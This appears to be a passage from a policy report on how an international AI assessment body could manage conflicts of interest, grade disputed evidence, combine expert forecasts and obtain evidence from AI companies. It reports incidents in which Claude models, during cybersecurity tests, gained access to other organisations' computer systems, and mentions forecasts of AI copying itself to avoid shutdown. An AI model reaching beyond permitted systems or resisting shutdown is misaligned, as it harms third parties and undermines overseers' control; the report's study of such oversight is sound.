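The critics had ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article has received grants from the Omidyar Network, whose fund is one of the panel's donors. The article and an editor's note disclosed both ties in a few lines.

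Tucker and colleagues compared three existing systems, which the table sets beside the UN Panel's.

| Body | How disclosure works | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | A searchable database holds individual members' forms | Each member's interests, at any time |
| World Health Organization | The organisation discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports | Interests relevant to that meeting or report |
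| IPCC | Members submit confidential forms for internal review | Only the exceptions that the IPCC makes public |
| UN Panel | Members disclose to the UN | No individual declarations in the July 2026 report |

The IPCC's policy (2024) has the weakest public disclosure of the three established systems but clear rules for handling interests. It covers authors, review editors, elected leaders and technical staff. Its disclosure form asks about jobs, consulting, research money, investments, patents, expert testimony and unpaid positions, and members update their information every year. If a reviewing body finds a conflict, the person can resolve it by selling the relevant asset or recusing themselves from the discussions and decisions it affects.

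When a conflict of interest cannot be resolved, the IPCC may still keep an author who makes a unique contribution, provided that it can protect the report from harm and publicly explains its decision. Its conflict-of-interest committee consists of the panel's elected leaders and two legal experts from UN agencies. Nobody may judge their own case, but leaders do judge close colleagues. An AI body could instead give outsiders a majority on its committee.

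The IPCC also disregards past interests that can no longer affect a person's behaviour, and jobs they might seek in future unless an application is pending. This is too lenient for AI, where researchers often move between universities and companies. Someone who left a developer last month may still feel loyal to former colleagues or hope to return. Requiring members to declare their employment over the past three years would address this without barring anyone.

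Tucker and colleagues favour published individual declarations, along with a standing committee and recusal rules. The main objection is privacy, since a public list of shareholdings and family interests could deter good candidates or expose them to harassment. Redaction can solve much of this problem. The EU's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors' *Standard Declaration of Interests (DOI) Form* covers the interests of spouses, children and parents, and the EU's science advice service has published a completed form with parts blacked out. An AI body could name each company and give a range for the value of each interest, but keep exact amounts confidential.

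The issue returned in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" after Byline Times found close ties between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic. Published declarations might have let readers find and judge such ties before a journalist reported them.

### One researcher with three interests

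The IPCC distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, which it uses to mean a strongly held point of view. Someone has a conflict if they could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions. Balancing the views on a team can manage bias, but a member with a conflict could still gain financially.

Suppose an AI body wants to appoint a safety researcher who left a frontier developer two years ago and still owns $300,000 of its shares. Half of the researcher's laboratory budget comes from a foundation whose founder was an early investor in the same company. The researcher has also said publicly that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction. The table applies the IPCC's distinction to each interest.

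| Interest | Disclosure | Recusal | Balance within the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Name the company and a range of values | Yes, from findings about the company, its competitors or rules that could affect their value, unless the researcher sells | Does not help, because the researcher would still gain |
| Grant | Name the funder, its link to the company, the amount and the end date | Yes, from findings about the funder, the company or the work the grant pays for | Helps, if colleagues have other sources of money |
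| View on extinction | State it in a public biography | No | Essential: include someone who finds extinction implausible |

The researcher's shares cause the most trouble. A chapter on frontier models may be almost entirely about this company and its competitors, so recusal would leave the researcher little to write. Selling the shares would solve the problem, but owners of shares in a private company often cannot sell when they wish. The body could invoke an exception like the IPCC's, though it should first check whether a safety researcher without shares could do the job. If one could, the shareholder should be a witness instead.

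Deciding how to treat the grant takes more judgement, because a five-year award that has just begun gives the funder less influence than one up for renewal during the drafting. The committee could therefore widen the recusal while a renewal is pending.

The researcher's shares and fear of extinction cannot be assumed to cancel out, even if the shares favour reassurance and the fear favours alarm. Nobody can know which will have more influence on a given sentence. The shares may not even favour reassurance, since strict safety rules might cost the company money or keep smaller competitors out of its market.

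Recusal should cover drafts as well as meetings. If every member can open every draft, as on the UN Panel, a recused member could stay out of a meeting and still read or comment on the resulting passage. The secretariat would have to block that member's access to those drafts, and the published report should list who was recused from which findings.

### Convictions and government jobs

Under the IPCC's policy, holding a view one believes to be correct, without standing to gain personally, is not a conflict of interest. This is sensible because a ban on strong opinions would exclude most people who have studied a subject for long. But a scientist who has defended a theory for 20 years may be less willing to abandon it than to sell a few shares.

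Some people also hold positions or earn income connected to their convictions. The IPCC form covers seats on the boards of advocacy groups, fees for public speaking, and expert testimony for a company or other organisation in legal or regulatory proceedings. Bengio, for example, is co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. Under such a policy, he would have to disclose that position but would not have to leave the body because of it. An AI body should add a rule that nobody leads the assessment of their own research, because in a field this small, members will often have created the benchmark or run the experiment under discussion.

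The team needs at least one person who can state the minority's best argument and notice when a draft leaves it out. Balance does not require equal numbers, because giving half the seats to a view held by one specialist in ten would misrepresent the field. The UN Panel lets members choose their working groups, which makes good use of their expertise, but people who agree may gather in the same group. The co-chairs could assign each group one member with a different view.

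Government employment calls for similar care, though it seldom brings direct financial gain. An official who contradicts a minister may lose a promotion or, in some countries, much more. Among the UN Panel's members, Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Neznamov chairs Russia's national AI ethics commission. Ukraine objected to the expert Russia nominated over links of this kind.

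The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI explains that all 40 members have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise gives members grounds to refuse a ministry's request, but it doesn't protect their jobs at home. Ressa acknowledged in June that the pull of governments and of industry money "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table".

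Excluding everyone on a government payroll would go too far, because it would rule out staff of public research agencies and leave some countries with few candidates. The *International AI Safety Report* instead puts governments' nominees on a separate panel that advises the chair. A body that admits government scientists as full members could have them declare official posts and stay out of findings about their own agency's tests or their own government's policies. A scientist from the UK AI Security Institute, for example, could explain how the institute tested a model, but someone else should judge whether the test was any good. At the IPCC, where governments approve reports, authors should also avoid approving text on a government's behalf if they helped to write it.

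## Weighing and reporting disputed evidence

Experts can settle some disagreements over a draft by checking a source. Other disagreements would continue however good the evidence became, because the experts want different things. The drafting chair therefore has to work out what kind of disagreement it is before the group weighs the evidence.

### Facts, tests, forecasts and values

Disputes about facts are the easiest to settle. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, but its only reference was a blog post by Google's chief executive, so the figure may describe a single company. Comparable figures from the other developers would settle the matter, if they agreed to provide them.

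People can also accept a test score and disagree about what the test measures. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks, tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best models of 2026 succeed on 83.1% of the tasks, up from 22.6% a year earlier. One expert may take this as a sign that a model could break into a hospital's network. Another may object that a real attacker has to find the flaw first and then avoid detection. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that benchmarks are most useful for showing that a capability exists. They provide much less information about how likely people are to use it, or with what consequences. An assessment can usually determine which skills a test leaves out, but it needs other evidence to determine how much those skills matter.

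Disputes about extrapolation concern whether a trend will continue and what will happen if it does. If the length of software task that agents can complete keeps doubling every few months, agents will soon handle tasks that take programmers weeks. Someone who expects shortages of energy and good training data may doubt that the doubling will continue. Assessors cannot settle this in advance, but they can set out what each forecast assumes and return to it later.

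Openly downloadable models let a country keep sensitive data at home and adapt a system to its own languages, but the developer cannot monitor misuse or withdraw the model. People who agree on these consequences may still disagree about whether a developer should release such a model, because their values differ. An assessment should describe the consequences and leave the choice to governments.

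Many draft sentences mix these disputes. For example, "Models that can hack are too dangerous to release" combines a test result, a forecast about attackers and a judgement about acceptable risk. The drafting group should split such a sentence before anyone grades it.

### The IPCC's two scales and IPBES's four categories

The IPCC uses two scales, which readers often confuse. The confidence scale describes how well the science supports a finding. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a confidence level from very low to very high. The likelihood scale describes how probable an outcome is, and authors use it only where they can justify a probability.

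| IPCC likelihood term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

High confidence does not imply high likelihood. Someone who has tested a fair die can be very confident that it is unlikely to land on six. Readers also interpret likelihood terms less strongly than authors intend. In experiments that David Budescu and colleagues published in 2009, people took "very likely" to mean well under 90%, and came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers. An AI body should therefore include the numbers every time it uses such terms.

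IPBES's main scheme uses four categories rather than probabilities. Potts and colleagues defined them in an appendix to the pollinator summary, adapting the scheme from guidance that Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider wrote for IPCC authors in 2000.

| | Little evidence, or evidence of low quality | Plenty of good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | Established but incomplete: studies generally agree, but they are few or address the question imprecisely | Well established: a synthesis of studies, or several independent studies, agree |
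| **Low agreement** | Inconclusive: limited evidence, with major gaps in knowledge | Unresolved: several independent studies exist but reach different conclusions |

"Evidence" here includes data, theory, models and expert judgement. A reference after each finding points to a traceable account, the passage in the full chapters where the authors explain how they weighed the evidence. A sceptical official can therefore check a grade without redoing the assessment.

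The difference between "unresolved" and "inconclusive" is useful to a research funder, because an unresolved question calls for finding out why the studies disagree and an inconclusive one calls for more studies. But a busy minister may take either to mean there is nothing to worry about. Many of the severe risks from AI would get one of these two grades, so the sentence that gives the grade should also state how bad the outcome could be.

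For most findings about AI, the IPBES categories are the better choice because authors can use them without inventing a probability. The likelihood terms suit forecasts of a defined event by a defined date. The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* did not attach terms of either kind to its key points, so readers cannot easily tell a finding supported by dozens of studies from one that relies on a single study.

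### Grading two claims

Suppose an assessor in July 2026 had to grade two claims using evidence from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The steps are the same for both:

1. Write the claim so that it could turn out to be false.
2. List the evidence and check whether the sources are independent.
3. Look for other explanations.
4. Find out whether informed critics accept the claim.
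5. Choose the grade.

The first claim is that the best AI systems of 2026 can do harder science, mathematics and software tasks than the best systems of early 2024. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The research organisation Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into an index, which has also risen. METR's measurements of task length, which use a different method, also show improvement.

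The claim is well established. Memorising the answers may have inflated some of the models' scores, but it cannot explain how a model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, since the flaw was previously unknown. Critics accept the claim too, including Kapoor and colleagues, who doubt that AI will transform society quickly but expect capabilities to keep improving.

Rewording the claim to say that progress has accelerated would lower its grade, because the evidence for acceleration is thinner. Epoch's index rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards, and METR found a shorter doubling time from October 2024. Both results depend partly on where the analyst places the break in the trend, and nobody knows whether a point on the index represents the same improvement at every level. The panel itself wrote in its opening chapter that measurements show "accelerating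 AI capabilities", but in a later chapter that progress was "potentially accelerating". On the July evidence, the right grade for the claim of acceleration was "established but incomplete".

The second claim, that AI is reducing young people's employment, is contested. The panel cites an American study which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers. This does not mean that 15% of them lost their jobs. Danish data show effects close to zero on employment, hours and wages. The panel also warns of "AI washing", or false and exaggerated claims about AI, particularly when companies attribute layoffs to AI.

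The assessor would do best to divide this claim into three.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Young Americans' employment in exposed occupations has fallen relative to that of other workers | One study, with a decline of about 15% | Established but incomplete |
| AI caused the fall | Exposed occupations were affected, but higher interest rates or earlier overhiring might have affected the same ones | Inconclusive |
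| AI is reducing young people's employment across countries | A decline in the United States and almost no effect in Denmark | Unresolved |

The panel was less consistent. In one passage, it treats the contrast between the two countries as evidence that the same technology produces different outcomes under different institutions. This is plausible, but the studies may also have measured different groups of workers. Elsewhere in the report, the panel says that current research supports no clear conclusion about labour-market effects. If the panel had been required to grade both statements, it would probably have noticed the conflict.

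### Asking experts when data run out

Nobody has data on a global catastrophe caused by AI. Assessors can still use expert elicitation, a formal method for obtaining and combining expert judgements, usually as probabilities. Engineers have long used it for nuclear safety. In a typical exercise:

1. The organisers define an event, a threshold and a date, so that everyone answers the same question.
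2. They choose experts with different backgrounds and views, and publish how they chose them.
3. Each expert privately gives an estimate, a range and reasons.
4. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their estimates.
5. The organisers publish the spread of final answers along with the reasons.

The Delphi method, which researchers have used for AI forecasts, relies on repeated rounds of anonymous feedback. Anonymity matters in a field with a few famous figures because a junior member may hesitate to contradict a Turing Award winner in person.

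The method takes a lot of time and money, and few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements without test results or incidents to calibrate on. They see the growing reliance on elicitation as partly a way to make up for poor tests. Some researchers have tried simulating experts with language models. This is cheap, but it relies on AI to judge the danger of systems like itself, and governments may not trust the answers.

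*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists three common distortions in expert surveys: the framing of the question, the selection of respondents, and anchoring, where a number that people have just seen influences their answers. It also shows how hard the results can be to interpret. The median forecast for human-level AI moved from 2061 in an earlier survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey. Researchers may have been responding to real progress or continuing an old habit of placing this milestone 15 to 25 years ahead.

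### Forecasts of catastrophe, from 2022 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, has done the most systematic work on disagreement about AI risk. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects. Participants worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons.

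AI experts and superforecasters remained far apart. Rose Hadshar and the institute reported that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, compared with 2.13% for the median superforecaster. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

Selection may explain part of the gap. In the tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common. A different sample of experts might have given a lower median. This does not make the experts wrong, since people may join a movement because the evidence convinced them.

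Past accuracy has not shown whether to trust superforecasters or experts more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Even a perfect record on such questions would be only weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction decades ahead.

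The Forecasting Research Institute then tried adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence might change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an almost permanent collapse, such as a population below one million for at least a million years.

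Neither group moved far towards the other. They looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030 and might narrow the gap. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point. But the two groups were much closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity at some point in the next thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI could become that dangerous, which is more useful for a policymaker to know than the 20% or the 0.12%.

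These studies are now mainly of historical interest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's current project, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts alongside superforecasters and the public. The paper reports that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Asking the same people again shows who has changed their mind. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first such update, on a question about AI's impact on society by 2040 that panelists originally answered in summer 2025.

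The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the newest results on catastrophe, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It gives experts' median probability that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts answered separately for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

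| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median is five times higher in the rapid-progress scenario for 2050 and 2100, and more than ten times higher for 2030. A reader who wants a single figure must first decide how likely each scenario is. The results cannot show whether experts have become more or less worried since 2022, because the earlier question did not specify a scenario and the panel has different members.

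Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. There was less disagreement about how likely the smaller disasters were. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public.

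The project also shows how easily wording can mislead. In an early survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events. It then presented the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert could expect about a quarter of the panel to choose that description and still consider rapid progress very unlikely. After readers pointed out the error, the institute revised both the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

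### What a single figure hides

Suppose five experts estimate the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. An assessor could combine these estimates in at least three ways.

The mean is the sum of the answers divided by five, or 12.6%. The median is the middle answer, 2%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the assessor converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root. The result is about 0.0297, which converts back to a probability of 2.9%.

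The answer varies sixfold between methods, and each method is sensitive to different experts. If the most worried expert moved from 50% to 90%, the mean would rise to 20.6% and the geometric figure to 4.4%, while the median would stay at 2%. If the least worried expert moved from 0.1% to 0.01%, the mean would barely change, but the geometric figure would fall to 1.8%.

There are reasonable arguments for each method. Someone who trusts all five experts equally and wants to calculate expected deaths should use the mean. The median protects the result against one extreme answer, but it would also ignore a lone expert who had noticed something important. The geometric method treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as about as important as the difference between 1% and 10%, so one very confident sceptic can greatly lower the result. The organisers should choose a method before they see the answers,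 because afterwards they could choose the one that gives the result they prefer.

A single combined estimate doesn't show that one expert considers catastrophe as likely as not while another gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance. A government that saw only "2%" might conclude that experts broadly agree the risk is small. If there are five experts, the assessor should print all five answers. If there are hundreds, it can give a chart or the range containing the middle half of the answers, along with the main reasons for high and low estimates.

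Experts who disagree about a probability may still agree on what to do. Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models may give very different figures for expected damage but rank protective measures in the same order. Similarly, the five experts might all rank independent testing above public information campaigns. An elicitation should therefore cover which measures would reduce the risk most, as well as how large the risk is.

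### Consensus as a rule

Under a consensus rule, members publish only what they can all accept. If those members come from rival countries, the text is hard to dismiss as partisan. At a UN briefing in June 2026, Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that members of its AI panel had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across national lines on most issues.

The rule works less well for severe but uncertain outcomes, as Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued when the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise left out the possibility of faster polar ice flow. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues, including Oppenheimer, extended the argument. They concluded that climate scientists tended to underestimate changes, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Their examples included predictions of Arctic ozone loss and the possible disintegration of the West Antarctic ice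 sheet. They suggested that norms such as restraint and scepticism make scientists demand more evidence for alarming claims than for reassuring ones.

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop saw the appeal of an IPCC for AI risk but had a similar worry. They thought that the IPCC's consensus structure had exposed it to pressure from governments that preferred low estimates, and that AI developers would have comparable incentives.

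AI scientists may not share the climate scientists' bias. Alarming claims about AI attract publicity and some research money, which could bias them in the other direction. A consensus can also exclude a well-supported reassuring view. The forecasts for the Mathematical Olympiad suggest caution about capabilities, but they cannot show whether experts underestimate harm.

There is a serious case against displaying dissent. An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product", and opponents of climate policy later used the same approach. They only had to make the science look undecided. A company facing new safety rules could likewise quote one dissenting member and ignore the other 39. Giving each side the same space can also mislead. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that just over half of the articles they sampled from leading American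 newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming, although scientists overwhelmingly blamed human activity.

These are good reasons to regulate minority statements, but not to ban them. Critics can exploit hidden dissent too, especially if a member complains to a journalist after publication. An AI body with 40 members could apply these rules:

- At least three members must sign a minority statement, so one person cannot create the appearance of a divided panel.
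- The statement must challenge a specific finding and cite evidence that readers can check.
- It has a strict word limit and appears beside the finding, with a reply from the majority.
- The report gives the number of members who hold each position.

A lone dissenter could still record a vote against a finding. The threshold of three is arbitrary and would sometimes exclude a person who turned out to be right. The authors should therefore also have to list any severe outcome they discussed but could not quantify, even if nobody wrote a minority statement about it. If the IPCC had put such a list beside its sea-level range in 2007, readers would have been less likely to mistake the top of the range, 59 centimetres, for the worst case.

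### How the UN Panel reached agreement

The UN Panel had less than five months to write its first report. At the June briefing, Yoshua Bengio said that each of its seven working groups covered one theme, such as the economy or human rights. A volunteer facilitator kept each group on schedule and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the full panel, but had no additional say over the text.

In April the members met in Madrid to agree on the report's structure and scope. Their discussions led to an editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group. The group met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions and reduce gaps between chapters, and any other member could attend. Most members had two or three meetings a week.

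According to its disclaimer, the finished report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. This let the panel publish on time without giving each member a veto. But the disclaimer does not show which points members rejected or how many objected, so a government cannot tell whether one member objected to a footnote or a dozen doubted a main finding.

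Ressa acknowledged to the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

Her warning that the report is a floor is important, but it is useful only if readers can also find out how much more concerned some members were. She also assumes that the more worried members were the ones who compromised. Some members may have agreed to a report that expresses more concern than they felt. Minority statements would have shown whether members compromised by accepting stronger or weaker language.

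The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI handled disagreement better on economics. It presented cautious productivity forecasts alongside a scenario in which automation raises output about tenfold while wages fall sharply, and explained that the results depend on assumptions about adoption and how easily machines can replace workers. Its discussion of loss of control, in the chapter on AI agents, is less balanced. The panel states that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy, but does not present the view of experts who find the catastrophic version implausible. It also promotes the report online with the "central warning" that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, without saying how many members share that view.

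### Publishing a disagreement

A body can publish a dispute in a standard form. It first states a claim narrow enough to test, then each position in words its supporters accept, the best evidence for each, and an observation that would help decide between them. It should also report how many members support each position and set a date for checking the result.

An entry on the dispute over young workers could state the claim that AI has reduced employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

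| Position | Evidence for it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the main cause of the decline | Employment fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers | Companies that adopted AI cut junior jobs no faster than similar companies that did not |
| Other causes matter more | Some companies exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, and Danish data show almost no effect | The decline continues after hiring recovers in other occupations, and is concentrated in companies that use AI heavily |
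| AI reduces young people's employment only under some labour-market institutions | The United States and Denmark had different outcomes | A Danish study of the same age group and occupations finds a similar decline |

The most useful new evidence would be payroll records by age, linked to data on which companies use AI and what they use it for. National statistical offices could collect this data but would need some help from AI developers. The entry gives governments a reason to ask for it.

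This form suits disputes about facts, measurement and extrapolation. For a dispute about values, the authors should replace the last column with the consequences of each choice, because observation cannot settle how much risk a government should accept. Some factual disputes will remain unresolved after any test the two sides can agree on, as the adversarial collaboration found.

The observation that would settle a dispute needs precise wording. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models were already on the market, though many people would call it a restriction.

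## Getting and using evidence held by AI companies

AI developers know which businesses use their models and for what tasks, so their records could help settle the dispute over young workers' jobs. Several harder disputes depend on company records too. Companies would refuse a request for everything relevant, and nobody would have time to read it all. An assessment body should instead ask only for records that could change its answers to specific questions.

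| What companies hold | Questions that depend on it | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What can the most capable AI do today? What will the public be able to use in a few months? | Describing the best model on sale as the best that exists |
| Full test results, including failed and repeated runs | How often does a model behave dangerously? | Treating a company's best result as typical |
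| Training records | Had the model already seen the test answers? Did its training reward deception? | Mistaking memorised answers for skill |
| Incident logs | Does misbehaviour seen in experiments also happen in ordinary operation? | Taking a lack of reports as a sign of safety |
| Usage data | Which tasks do employers give to AI? How heavily do people rely on AI companions? | Relying on what people remember or admit in surveys |

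A company may not know what is in its own records. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth incident, which its staff found in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. If an outsider had asked for a complete list on 31 July, Anthropic would have unknowingly left out the fourth incident.

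### Four ways to handle industry evidence

Other fields have dealt with this problem for decades. The table compares three of their methods with the newest one in AI.

| Method | Evidence used | Why companies cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) uses public evidence only | Published studies and public government documents | It does not need their cooperation | It cannot use important unpublished results |
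| The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews company dossiers | Studies that manufacturers must submit, plus published research | They cannot sell a pesticide in the EU without approval | The manufacturer pays for and runs many of the studies |
| The Montreal Protocol's technical panels seat industry engineers | Members' practical knowledge, plus published research | They learn about substitutes and help to judge what is feasible | Members may protect a product that has no good substitute |
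| Embedded assessors work inside an AI company | Internal models, records and interviews | They want public trust and have made public promises | The company can limit access and redact the evidence |

### The glyphosate dispute

In 2015 IARC and EFSA reached apparently opposite conclusions about glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. In March, 17 experts convened by IARC classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". They found limited evidence that it causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, an immune system cancer, in people. They also found sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in laboratory animals and strong evidence of biological effects, such as DNA damage, that could lead to cancer. In November, EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". Experts from all but one of the EU countries taking part agreed.

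Some of the difference arose because EFSA and IARC had different evidence. EFSA's reviewers had a dossier from a group of manufacturers, including Monsanto, with full reports of unpublished animal studies. IARC's experts knew of some of these studies from a published review but set them aside because the review gave too little detail.

The choice of evidence can greatly affect an assessment. In 2019, Charles Benbrook compared IARC's assessment of glyphosate with one by the US Environmental Protection Agency. The EPA relied mostly on unpublished tests for DNA damage that manufacturers had commissioned, 99% of which were negative. IARC relied mostly on peer-reviewed studies, 70% of which were positive. Benbrook had been an expert witness in lawsuits over glyphosate. His figures don't show which set of evidence was more accurate, and either could be biased, since manufacturers have a reason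 to prefer reassuring results and journals may prefer to publish alarming ones.

IARC's rule also kept out evidence from government scientists. A large American study of people who apply pesticides had found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but its researchers had not yet published the result. Aaron Blair, who chaired IARC's expert group, had worked on the study and knew about the data. Reuters reported in 2017 that Blair had testified that the data would have made IARC's classification less likely. The result appeared in a journal in 2018.

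IARC and EFSA also differed partly because they asked different questions. IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer under some circumstances, not how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. Its experts also considered studies of commercial weedkillers, which contain other ingredients. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself, because EU countries authorise the finished products separately, and it also calculated how much a person could safely consume. In 2016 a joint expert meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet. That is compatible with IARC's finding, since a substance that can cause cancer may still be harmless in the amounts found in food.

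EFSA had also rejected the claim that glyphosate was a carcinogenic hazard, so this common explanation does not account for the whole dispute. The two groups weighed some of the same evidence differently. In a mouse study from 1983, three of the 50 males on the highest dose had kidney tumours. IARC's experts gave weight to a statistical test for a trend across the doses. The European reviewers put more weight on comparisons between each dosed group and the untreated mice, which showed no significant difference. More data would not have settled this unless both groups had first agreed on how to analyse it.

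Later disclosures damaged trust in the industry's evidence. Court documents released in 2017 suggested that Monsanto employees had helped to write an influential review from 2000 that found glyphosate safe, and the journal retracted it in 2025. A 2019 study for members of the European Parliament examined the German draft on which EFSA based its review. It found that about half the text in the chapters on published health studies came from the manufacturers' application without proper attribution. The German agency replied that it was normal practice to reuse such text after checking it. But readers could not tell which judgements were the agency's own, even if it had checked every sentence.

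Since 2021, the EU has required companies to notify the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) of studies they commission for an application before those studies begin. If a company then leaves a study out of the application without a good reason, EFSA can refuse to treat the application as valid. An AI assessment body cannot withhold permission to sell a model, but it could similarly ask developers to register important safety tests in advance, so that any missing results would be visible.

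### Engineers on the ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Since 1990, its technical panel has advised governments on how industries can replace these chemicals. The committees that help the panel include engineers from companies that made or used them. A separate scientific panel assesses the state of the ozone layer, so the engineers do not judge whether their employers' products cause harm.

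This worked well for halons, gases used to put out fires. Fire-protection specialists on the halon committee found that the world could stop making halons much sooner than the treaty required. In 1992 governments moved the end of production in rich countries from 2000 to 1994. Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, argued that companies sent good engineers partly because the committees helped solve problems the companies already had. The committee on methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, found it much harder to agree, since many growers had no good substitute and would lose money without it.

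Engineers from AI developers would be most useful on questions such as how quickly companies could install a safeguard or what it would cost. When the question is whether a particular model is dangerous, their position is closer to that of the methyl bromide users, so it would be safer to hear them as witnesses.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Embedded assessors can see evidence that no company would publish, and METR has the most experience with this work. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models for a pilot study and gave it access to the raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

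Outside reviewers can catch simple mistakes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a negative one, and that the survey was too small and too poorly framed to provide much evidence. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

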